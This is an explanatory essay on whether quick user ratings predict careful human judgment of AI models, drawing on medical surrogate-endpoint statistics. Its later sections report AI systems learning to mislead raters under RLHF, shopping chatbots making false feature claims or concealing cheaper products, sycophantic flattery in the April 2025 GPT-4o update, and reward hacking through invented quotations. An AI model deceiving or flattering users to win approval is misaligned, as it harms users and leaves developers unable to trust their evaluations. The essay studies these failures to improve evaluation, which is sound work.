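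Schultzberg uses two invented datasets to prove that neither capture nor trial-level association implies the other. In one of them, translated into ratings, each update raises the average quick rating by 1 or 2 points and, independently of that gain, raises or lowers considered judgment by 1 point. Within each update, considered judgment depends on the version only through the quick rating, so capture holds. But higher-rated responses are better in some updates and worse in others, so a developer who learns that an update gained 2 points in ratings can't tell whether considered judgment rose or fell.

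In the other set, every update changes quick ratings and considered judgment by the same average amount, so the gain in one perfectly predicts the gain in the other. Capture still fails because individual ratings contain random error.

The case in which capture holds is artificial, since ratings would have to point the wrong way in half of all updates. Random errors on single responses largely cancel out over thousands of ratings, so the case in which capture fails is more realistic.

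### Removing noise from past results

Developers can only estimate the gains from past updates, and errors in those estimates make the relationship look weaker. Schultzberg illustrates this with a customer-support system. Across changes to the system, the true gains on the automated test have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the true gains in the share of problems resolved have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard errors of the estimates are 1 point and 0.3 points. If the true R² is 0.6, the developer will on average observe about

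0.6 × 4 / (4 + 1) × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.24.

Each fraction is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the noise variance. Noise weakens the correlation between average gains just as it weakens the correlation between individual verdicts. A developer who didn't correct the 0.24 for noise might discard a useful test.

The correction subtracts the noise variance from each observed variance before calculating R². In the example, the variance of the test gains falls from 5 to 4 and that of the resolution gains from 0.18 to 0.09, which restores the R² of 0.6. Schultzberg checked the method on simulated records of 200 changes. With a true R² of 0.5 and noise as large as the real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The correction removed most of the bias, but individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

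It also assumes that the errors in the two gains are unrelated. This is a problem when developers collect quick and considered verdicts on the same responses, as they must to test capture. If the new version's sampled responses happen to be unusually good, both gains will look too large. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average corrected R² from 0.61 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Developers can avoid this inflation by estimating the two gains from separate random sets of prompts, or they can measure the correlation and allow for it, as Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend for drug trials.

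Past records can also mislead if the company collected considered judgments only for versions that had already done well on quick ratings. The correction for noise can then make the relationship look perfect, even though the narrower range of ratings might be expected to make it look weaker. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the true gains on the surrogate have a variance of 1 and the noise adds 0.5. If the company keeps only updates with above-average observed gains, the observed variance falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves about 0.05, and dividing by this gives an impossible R² above 1, which the software reduces to 1, although the true value is 0.6. Statisticians can adjust for this if they know how the company selected updates, but it is safer to collect considered judgments for some of the rejected versions too.

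### Deciding which updates to release

Once developers have estimated the relationship, they can calculate the chance that a new update will fail to improve the true endpoint. In the customer-support example, with an R² of 0.6, an observed gain of 2.94 points on the automated test predicts a gain of 0.28 points in problems resolved. The standard deviation of the prediction error is 0.22 points, so there is a 10 percent chance that the true effect is zero or negative. If the company accepts that risk, 2.94 points is its surrogate threshold effect. It releases any update that gains at least this much and drops any that loses 3.02 points or more, because such an update has at most a 10 percent chance of helping. It tests everything in between on real users in an A/B test. Developers using quick ratings would collect considered judgments for these in-between updates instead.

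Small gains are therefore weak evidence. With the same figures, an update that gains 1 point on the automated test still has about a one-in-three chance of doing no good. The two thresholds aren't equally far from zero because the average past change was slightly beneficial.

The number of decisions that the company can make without further testing depends heavily on R².

| True R² | Gain needed for release | Released | Dropped | Tested further |
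|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Even with an R² of 0.9, which few medical surrogates achieve, more than half of the updates need further testing. Such a surrogate mainly lets the company skip further testing of the clearest successes and failures. Making the automated test more precise helps somewhat. With an R² of 0.6, halving the test's standard error lowers the release threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, while doubling it raises the threshold to 5.18.

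These figures assume that the company knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg also simulated companies that had to estimate it from past changes and aimed for at most a 5 percent chance of failure. Their average failure rate was well below that, but 20 percent of companies with 100 past changes got a rule that failed more than 5 percent of the time, as did 6 percent of those with 400. The calculation also assumes that the surrogate measures both versions equally well. If a judge scores one version's answers less accurately, this can distort the measured gain however many answers the company collects.

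### The danger of combining unlike updates

A developer with few examples of each kind of update will be tempted to analyze them together, but this can produce a strong correlation between gains in quick ratings and gains in considered judgment even when there is none within each kind. Suppose one kind of update lowers both measures by 3 points on average, and another raises both by 3. Within each kind, the gains on each measure have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated, so ratings don't help in choosing between two updates of the same kind. Yet the combined data have an R² of 0.81 because one kind of update is better than the other.

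A developer could easily find a misleadingly high correlation between quick ratings and considered judgment by including comparisons between models several years apart. The newer models would probably win on both by wide margins. That correlation would be little help in choosing between two release candidates that differ only in their final training.

Analyzing different kinds of updates together can also lead to bad releases. Schultzberg simulated one kind of change resembling prompt edits, with an R² of 0.72, and another resembling replacements of the underlying model, with an R² of 0.02. Combining them gave an R² of 0.27. When the company applied a rule based on the combined data to the second kind, 10.6 percent of its releases failed to help, although it had aimed for at most 5 percent. A rule based only on the second kind would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every update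 for testing.

Developers should therefore define the kinds of update before they look at the results, though they may miss some important differences. In another simulation, one change in five came from an unidentified group with a weaker relationship. The estimated R² was close to the true value for the whole set (0.34 against 0.33), but 26 percent of released changes failed to help, against a target of 10 percent. A few updates that get thumbs-up through flattery, mixed with many that get them through better answers, might cause a similar failure.

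### A test on news headlines

Schultzberg applied the full method to data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly selected readers. Schultzberg used part of the archive and, after excluding faulty and very small experiments, analyzed 183 headline changes. The language model GPT-4o-mini scored each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it conveyed what readers would get. The true endpoint was the share of readers who clicked.

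Both measures were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the scores and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise alone couldn't have hidden a strong relationship. The corrected R² was 0.023. At a 10 percent risk of failure, the method required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so it sent every headline for testing. Schultzberg also divided the changes into ten kinds, such as headlines that gained or lost a particular feature. The highest R² was 0.15, and none of the kinds showed a clear relationship, but each kind included only 9 to 27 changes.

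The method worked as it should here, since it did not rely on a poor surrogate. The result is unsurprising, because a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks than a clear one. It provides no evidence for or against human ratings, because the surrogate was an automated judge and the endpoint was a click, which is a quick reaction closer to a thumbs-up than to a considered judgment.

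### How many versions a developer needs

Most developers have far fewer than 183 comparable updates with both quick ratings and considered judgments. Suppose a company has 20 and finds a correlation of 0.7 between the gains in each. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.37 to 0.87. R² could therefore be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.76, so the rating might be almost worthless as a substitute for considered judgment, or a better substitute than diastolic blood pressure is for stroke. This calculation also doesn't allow for noise in the estimated gains.

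To meet IQWiG's standard, with the lower end of the interval at 0.85, the company would need about 86 trials if it observed a correlation of 0.9, or 15 if it observed 0.95. A small number of past versions can therefore validate a rating only if the observed correlation is nearly perfect.

Collecting considered judgments for all these trials would also be expensive. Suppose the considered win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the new version, varies between updates with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 400 judgments per update, the standard error is 2.5 points and the reliability of the estimated gains is 0.8. At $86 per judgment, the figure from *GDPval*, 20 updates would cost about $690,000.

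If more versions are available, collecting fewer judgments on each is usually better. For the same money, the company could collect 100 judgments on each of 80 updates. The reliability would fall to 0.5, but if the true correlation were 0.7, the standard error of the corrected estimate would fall from about 0.16 to 0.12 (assuming the quick ratings were precise). Developers may be able to find 80 versions by including candidates they never released. Successive snapshots from one training run are less useful because they share training data and probably the same faults.

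A company with only a few updates could use a simpler measure. For each trial, Hughes and colleagues calculate the chance that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, first on the true endpoint and then on the surrogate. They subtract the second figure from the first, which for AI models resembles subtracting the quick win rate from the considered win rate. They then average the differences across trials and calculate a prediction interval, which gives the range where the next trial's difference is likely to fall, whereas a confidence interval shows only the uncertainty about the average.

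Suppose the considered win rate averaged 2 points below the quick win rate across ten past updates. If the standard error of that average is 1.5 points and the true difference varies between updates with a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average difference runs from −5.4 to +1.4. The 95 percent prediction interval for the difference in a new update is much wider, from −11.7 to +7.7. An update that won 58 percent of quick comparisons might therefore win anywhere from 46 to 66 percent on considered judgment. The company would need a quick win rate of about 62 percent to be confident that the update would win most considered comparisons. This method assumes that the difference between the win rates doesn't depend on how much the quick rating rose, which is doubtful if the largest gains come from training hard on ratings.

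### What to record about past versions

A usable set of past trials would include some updates that raised quick ratings, some that lowered them, and some that barely changed them. The company should choose which versions to submit for considered judgment without regard to their ratings, or at least record how it chose them. For each trial, it should record the gains in quick ratings and in considered judgment, their standard errors, the number of raters and judges, and whether both gains were measured on the same prompts.

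The protocols also need to stay the same across versions. If the company gave judges ten minutes per answer for early versions and an hour for later ones, the gains in considered judgment wouldn't be comparable. Gains in ratings wouldn't be comparable either if it switched from paid raters to users' thumbs-up. If a change is unavoidable, the company could use both the old and new protocols on some of the same versions and measure the difference.

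Each record should describe what the developers changed, such as the underlying model, its instructions or the preference data, and how strongly they trained the model on ratings. If one kind of update has too few trials, statisticians can partly combine it with others, using methods that let the relationship between gains in ratings and gains in considered judgment vary by kind of update. Bujkiewicz and colleagues note that these methods need a fairly large number of trials from at least three groups, and preferably more.

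Old trials may also stop being relevant. In advanced colorectal cancer, survival without progression once seemed an almost perfect surrogate for overall survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new treatments that doctors could offer after the cancer had progressed. The way people use AI models and what they expect from them are likely to change much faster than cancer treatment, so a company should check whether the relationship in its older trials still holds in newer ones.

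The most direct check is to predict results the company already has. It can leave out each trial in turn, estimate the relationship from the others, and see whether the prediction interval contains the actual gain in considered judgment. It should also predict the newest trials from the older ones alone, since this is closer to the decision it will face. About 95 percent of the actual gains should fall inside 95 percent intervals. With 20 trials, 17 or 18 inside would still be compatible with correct intervals, so the company should also look at what the misses have in common. Three misses in both directions could be chance. But if three updates all made the model more agreeable and all improved considered judgment less than predicted, the company would have reason to test the next such update directly.

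## When ratings rise and considered judgment falls

Ratings that overstate an update's benefit will disappoint a developer, but ratings that show a benefit when the update does harm will lead the developer to release a worse model. The same kind of reversal, called the surrogate paradox, led to deaths in CAST. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* that a treatment can improve a surrogate and harm patients even when surrogate and outcome are perfectly correlated. Suppose that, among patients on the same drug, each extra point on a blood test goes with exactly one more month of life. If a new drug adds two points and two months for everyone, but also does damage that takes away five months, then patients with higher scores still live longer than others on the same drug, but everyone on the new drug dies three months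 sooner.

### How a reversal comes about

In a 2013 paper, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three causes. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some people, but not in those whom a better surrogate would have helped.

Side effects are the usual bypass in medicine. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of chemotherapy, which can stop a cancer from progressing for six months while damaging the heart and kidneys. For ratings, a bypass is any change in the model that hurried raters don't notice but that affects considered judgment, such as a rise in invented citations.

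Persuasion has a similar effect. A model may learn to sound more confident or to praise the user's reasoning, and so get thumbs-up that its answers don't deserve. This alone would raise ratings without changing considered judgment. Considered judgment falls if the model also drops something useful that made its answers less appealing, such as a warning, or if users come to regret acting on an answer they trusted too much.

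A hidden common cause can make a poor surrogate look reliable. When users rate single answers, differences in prompt difficulty can be such a cause. Yin and colleagues repeat an invented example about heart-rhythm drugs, in which there are two types of patients that doctors can't tell apart.

| Hidden type | Share of patients | Normal rhythm without drug | Normal rhythm with drug | Good outcome if rhythm is abnormal | Good outcome if rhythm is normal |
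|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| B | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |

Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a normal rhythm by 62 points, and giving everyone a normal rhythm would raise the share with a good outcome by 30 points. Yet even without any side effect, the drug lowers the share with a good outcome by 4.9 points. Nearly all the improvement in rhythm is in type A patients, who do well anyway, while the drug worsens rhythm in type B patients, who depend on a normal rhythm.

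Ratings can rise while considered judgment falls if an update improves some kinds of conversation and harms others. Suppose 70 percent of a chatbot's conversations are small talk and 30 percent are medical questions. In small talk, careful judges approve 95 percent of responses, whether or not users liked them. On medical questions, they approve 90 percent of the responses users liked and 20 percent of those users disliked. An update makes the chatbot funnier but its medical answers vaguer.

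| | Small talk | Medical questions | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, old version | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| Thumbs-up, new version | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| Considered approval, old version | 95% | 69% | 87.2% |
| Considered approval, new version | 95% | 62% | 85.1% |

Thumbs-up rise by 11 points and considered approval falls by 2.1, although the update has not fooled anyone and a thumbs-up on a medical answer means the same as before. A developer who looked at medical questions separately would see that ratings fell there, without collecting any considered judgments. This helps only with the kinds of prompt the developer thinks to separate.

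A treatment may harm many people even when it improves the average outcome. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse, and a better surrogate harms nobody, yet the treatment harms 23.5 percent of people. The average rises by 3 points because the treatment helps 26.5 percent. They compare this to warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes dangerous bleeding in some patients.

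Drug trials can't count the people a treatment harms, because researchers never observe the same person both with and without it (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*). AI developers can count the answers an update makes worse by having judges compare the old and new models' answers to each prompt. If an update improves 26.5 percent of answers and worsens 23.5 percent, its developer would want to know which ones it worsens before releasing it for a net gain of 3 percentage points.

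### Conditions that rule out a reversal

Statisticians have worked out conditions under which the paradox can't occur. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) traces one set of three to a 2002 paper by Wang and Taylor, and Ma and colleagues restate a similar set from 2011. In terms of ratings, they are:

1. Considered judgment never falls as the quick rating rises: E(T | S = s, Z) does not decrease with s, for at least one of the two versions.
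2. The new version shifts the whole distribution of ratings upward: P(S > s | Z = 1) ≥ P(S > s | Z = 0) for every s.
3. At equal rating, judges find the new version no worse: E(T | S = s, Z = 1) ≥ E(T | S = s, Z = 0) for every s.

Here E(T | S = s, Z) is the average considered judgment of a version's responses that received rating s. To see why the conditions are enough, start with the old version's average and change it in two steps. First give the old version the new version's ratings, keeping its approval rate at each rating. The average can't fall, because ratings have moved up and approval doesn't decrease with the rating. Then replace the old approval rates with the new version's, which are at least as high at every rating. The average can't fall here either, and it is now the new version's average. (If approval rises with the rating only for the new version, the same argument works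 with the steps in the opposite order.)

A developer can check the upward shift from quick ratings alone. With thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, the shift only requires a larger share of thumbs-up. On a five-point scale, a higher average is not enough, because the new version might also receive more of the lowest ratings. Paired verdicts on the old version are enough to check that considered judgment rises with the rating.

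Comparing the two versions at equal ratings is harder, because it requires considered judgments of the new version's responses. In the chatbot example, judges approve about 93 percent of liked responses from the old version and 94 percent from the new one, so a developer who examined only liked responses would find nothing wrong. But approval of disliked responses falls from 77 to 60 percent, because more of them are now medical answers. This is another reason to include disliked responses in the sample.

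All three conditions use only verdicts that a developer can collect. VanderWeele's conditions are stricter because they must also hold for every value of the hidden common cause, which nobody can check directly. A developer who collects only choices between two responses will also need a separate rating of each response to test the three conditions.

A developer with enough considered judgments of the new version to test the third condition can use them to check directly whether the version is worse. The conditions are more useful for studying past updates, because they can show which kinds of change led to lower considered judgments at the same rating. But *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) warns that conditions confirmed in one study guard against the paradox in the next only if the relationship between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely.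 A developer who found no problem in five updates that made answers clearer has little reason to expect the same of a sixth that makes them friendlier.

Failing the conditions doesn't prove a reversal, either. In the earlier thumbs-up example, one version's liked responses received considered approval 74 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the old version. That violates the third condition, but overall considered approval still rose by 0.8 points because more responses were liked.

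### Models that learned to mislead their raters

The surrogate paradox is a particular danger when developers train on ratings, because training rewards whatever wins approval, including persuasion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge whether the models' answers were correct. After training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long passage and 18 points on programming problems.

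Developers have long since replaced those small models, and the tasks had right answers that the researchers could look up. Researchers have since studied what happens to people who act on a model's advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Each customer had to choose among three products and needed one particular feature, but only the chatbot could see the full specifications. For example, a customer might need 8K resolution and want the cheapest television that had it.

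Liang and colleagues scored each customer's choice by what they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the essential feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

Liang and colleagues trained one set of models on immediate feedback. A simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two stores and said which had given better service. They trained the other set with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In this method, the customer first decided what to buy, and a language model then simulated the result, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution, before the customer compared the stores. In each setting, they collected 11,000 such comparisons for training and validation, all from the language model Llama-3.1-70B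 rather than from people.

Hindsight helps because an evaluator who hasn't yet seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot can influence the prediction. A false claim of 8K resolution makes the customer expect to be happy with the purchase. When the outcome is simulated from the actual specifications, the chatbot gains nothing from the claim once the customer learns the truth. The simulation needn't be very accurate, as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. True utility after training was 0.18 when the larger model simulated the outcomes and 0.12 when a much smaller one did.

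In tests with simulated customers, a developer choosing between two models by their ratings would have picked the one that misled customers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model trained on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 but a true utility of −0.71. The model trained with hindsight had a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two models on 200 people, who each completed one invented shopping task. Half used the model trained on immediate feedback, and half used the one trained with hindsight. Everyone rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

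| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The 0.05 difference in immediate ratings is well within chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.28 points either side. With real people, the immediate ratings therefore failed to distinguish two models that differed by more than a point in hindsight. For a developer deciding what to release, that is nearly as bad as if the ratings had favored the worse model.

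The tasks made hindsight unusually easy. People learned within minutes whether a product had one required feature, whereas the results of career or medical advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things. Participants also weren't spending their own money. The simulated judge agreed with the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios where Liang and colleagues compared them, but with so few scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70 percent.

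Hindsight training also left the chatbot a way to mislead. Customers learned only about the product they bought, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had hidden a better one. In one case, a hindsight-trained chatbot told a customer that only a $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks, although a $770 one had them too. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher and would have had no reason to complain after learning that its racks were adjustable.

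### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts don't warrant it. OpenAI released the update over two days, April 24 and 25, 2025. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

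OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In some cases, memory increased it too.

OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test had generally looked good before the release. The expert testers didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It had to decide whether some testers' sense that the model's behavior was slightly off was enough on its own to hold back the update. OpenAI launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

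The released model complimented users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI admitted in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on May 2, it also promised to block releases over problems with honesty, reliability or personality even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

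The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same kind of click that OpenAI had used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter them and then do better in an A/B test that counts clicks. Only the expert testers in this process gave verdicts that resembled considered judgment, and OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh a few testers' unease against favorable user data.

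Still, the only evidence is OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures for how much ratings rose or how considered judgment would have compared. Because several changes went out together, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks. User feedback also helped reveal the problem once the update reached everyone.

### What sycophancy does to users later

Experiments since then have varied sycophancy and measured more than ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) includes a live study in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one rated its responses 0.38 points higher and were 0.51 points more inclined to use it again. They were also 1.06 points more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship.

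The chatbot agreed with users whatever the merits of their case, so its agreement was no evidence of who was to blame. Those who became surer of themselves had no good reason to, though some may have been in the right and would have been mistaken to apologize.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as relationships and habits. All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. A second pass also removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

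People consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being or in time spent with other people.

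The loss of satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues planned that measure as exploratory. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, or had already done it, so that agreement would be more likely to do harm. Ordinary conversations might show a smaller effect. In a separate experiment, they tested one possible cause, that the chatbot had turned people against those they were in conflict with, but found no sign of this after a single conversation.

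The results also suggest that asking users again later may not be enough. People still preferred the sycophantic chatbot after three weeks, so a company that measured long-term satisfaction would have judged it a success. The harm appeared only when the researchers asked about the rest of the participants' lives. A company concerned about such effects would have to include them in its definition of considered judgment.

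Giving people a choice doesn't solve the problem either. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Asking people which chatbot was most useful might therefore produce a different answer from asking which one they wanted to keep using.

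Using a chatbot may change the preferences that ratings are supposed to measure. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect may not last. If it does last, users will increasingly approve of a company's product, partly because the product has changed what they want.

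### Ratings from people who don't notice the harm

People are unlikely to mark down a response for a harm they don't notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An automated classifier looked for three kinds of conversation: those that might leave users with false beliefs, those in which users handed over moral judgments to the AI, and those in which they handed over personal decisions. All three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

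The classifier also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed it. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's judgment or sent messages it had written for them. Those users often regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". They had returned to the same conversation after seeing the consequences, so they were rating it in hindsight.

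One would expect this pattern if users lower their ratings for harm only after they recognize it. Other explanations are possible, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful response. People who want validation may be easier to please whatever the AI does, and people who rate conversations aren't typical users. Even the most common kind of severe case was also rare, appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

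Commercial persuasion may be equally hard for users to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose a book under five conditions, some with a persuasive chatbot. Their confidence that the book would suit them was high in every condition and did not differ significantly between conditions. The promoted books may have suited them just as well, but people can't easily judge that before reading the book.

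### Cases where ratings and outcomes moved together

High ratings often go with good results. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot that helped people set goals with a written questionnaire and a control group. Average ratings were 6.83 for the chatbot, 5.47 for the questionnaire and 4.73 for the control, and the study found that the chatbot also improved people's progress toward their goals. Two weeks later, the chatbot's leads in ratings and in making people feel accountable to someone had both narrowed. The study tested only one chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people would rate the better of two chatbots higher.

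Training on human preferences doesn't always amplify users' biases. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 responses to each, and used a reward model to pick the best. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. Selecting by its scores didn't substantially raise or reduce the share of responses that took over the user's judgment, although users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would have suggested a rise. This result shows that a bias in users' ratings need not carry over into a reward that also reflects other goals.

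The shopping experiment suggests when immediate ratings can be trusted. They correlated with true utility for the model trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the model trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). The same kind of people answered the same question in both cases. Apparently they could tell good service from bad when the chatbot was mostly truthful, but not when training had rewarded it for telling them what they wanted to hear. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the two correlations differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

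A developer can therefore trust ratings more when they played no part in training the model. That includes ratings on a question never used in training, though the model may still have learned to please raters in general.

### When raters judge two versions unequally

Ratings can also make a real improvement look like a loss, even if raters are only slightly less accurate on one version than on the other. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg shows this with an AI judge, but the arithmetic is the same for human raters. Suppose 63 percent of an old version's answers are good and 65 percent of a new version's are, a true gain of 2 points. Raters like 90 percent of the old version's good answers and 5 percent of its bad ones.

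If they were equally accurate on the new version, its share of liked answers would be 1.7 points higher. The ratings would understate the gain but get its direction right. Now suppose that they like only 87 percent of the new version's good answers, perhaps because it admits uncertainty more often and hesitant answers look weaker. The shares of liked answers are then

old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55 percent

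new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30 percent

The true gain of 2.0 points has become an apparent loss of 0.25.

A difference of the same size can hide a decline. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 65 to 64 percent, but the new version's bad answers are more persuasive, so raters like 8 percent of them instead of 5. If raters like 90 percent of the good answers from both versions, the share of liked answers rises from 60.25 to 60.48 percent even though the model has become worse.

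More ratings won't correct this, so the developer has to measure how accurate the raters are on each version, using considered judgments of a random sample of answers from both. If raters like 87 percent of one version's good answers and 90 percent of the other's, the developer would need about 1,770 good answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Only about two-thirds of the answers are good, so the developer would need roughly 2,800 considered judgments per version.

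## How far training can push before the rating stops predicting

A developer may confirm that quick ratings predict considered judgment on a model's ordinary responses, then train the model on those ratings until it mostly writes responses that used to be rare. The earlier test provides little evidence that the ratings still predict considered judgment on these responses. Doctors face a similar problem when they raise the dose of a drug. If a trial shows that 10 milligrams a day prevents strokes, they still know little about what 100 milligrams would do.

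Even best-of-n sampling, the simplest form of optimization pressure, can cause this problem. A model writes n responses to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest predicted rating. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains an invented quotation from a famous expert, that the reward model always scores such responses highest, and that considered judges always reject them. A developer who checks 500 unselected responses has a 61 percent chance of seeing no fake quotations, so the ratings may seem to predict considered judgment very well. But the chance that the reward model picks a response with a fake quotation is 1 percent when n is 10, 10 percent when n is 100, and 63 percent when n is 1,000.

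### Why highly rated responses are different

Part of any high rating is luck. If a rating equals a response's true quality X plus an unrelated error Z that averages zero, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected quality = average + (rating − average) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If error accounts for half the variance in ratings, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is on average only 1 point better than the mean. Stronger selection still finds better responses, but the ratings overstate the gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that this kind of error alone can't make true quality fall as ratings rise.

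Quality can fall when training moves the model outside the range where anyone tested the ratings. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better among those that raters compared, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Training then produces answers far longer than any the raters saw, and the extra length no longer improves them.

Medical statisticians face a milder version of this problem when they apply a surrogate to new patients. Liu and colleagues' method adjusts for differences in patients' characteristics but assumes patients with the same characteristics would respond alike in both groups. A developer could adjust similarly for a change in the mix of prompts. That wouldn't help with training, which changes how the model answers the same prompt.

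A model may also learn to exploit the rater, as the shopping chatbots did when they claimed features that customers couldn't check. These responses can be ordinary in length and style, so a developer won't find them by looking for unusual ones.

### An experiment with a known true score

Measuring these effects with people would take a very large number of considered judgments. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true endpoint. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as surrogates, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score highly on a surrogate and tracked its score from the large reward model. The surrogate score kept rising, while the score from the large reward model rose at first and later fell.

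They measured optimization pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the trained model's responses have moved from the starting model's:

KL = average of log(probability under trained model / probability under starting model)

The average is over the trained model's responses, and log is the natural logarithm. If training eliminated responses that held half of the starting model's probability and doubled the probability of each of the others, the KL divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

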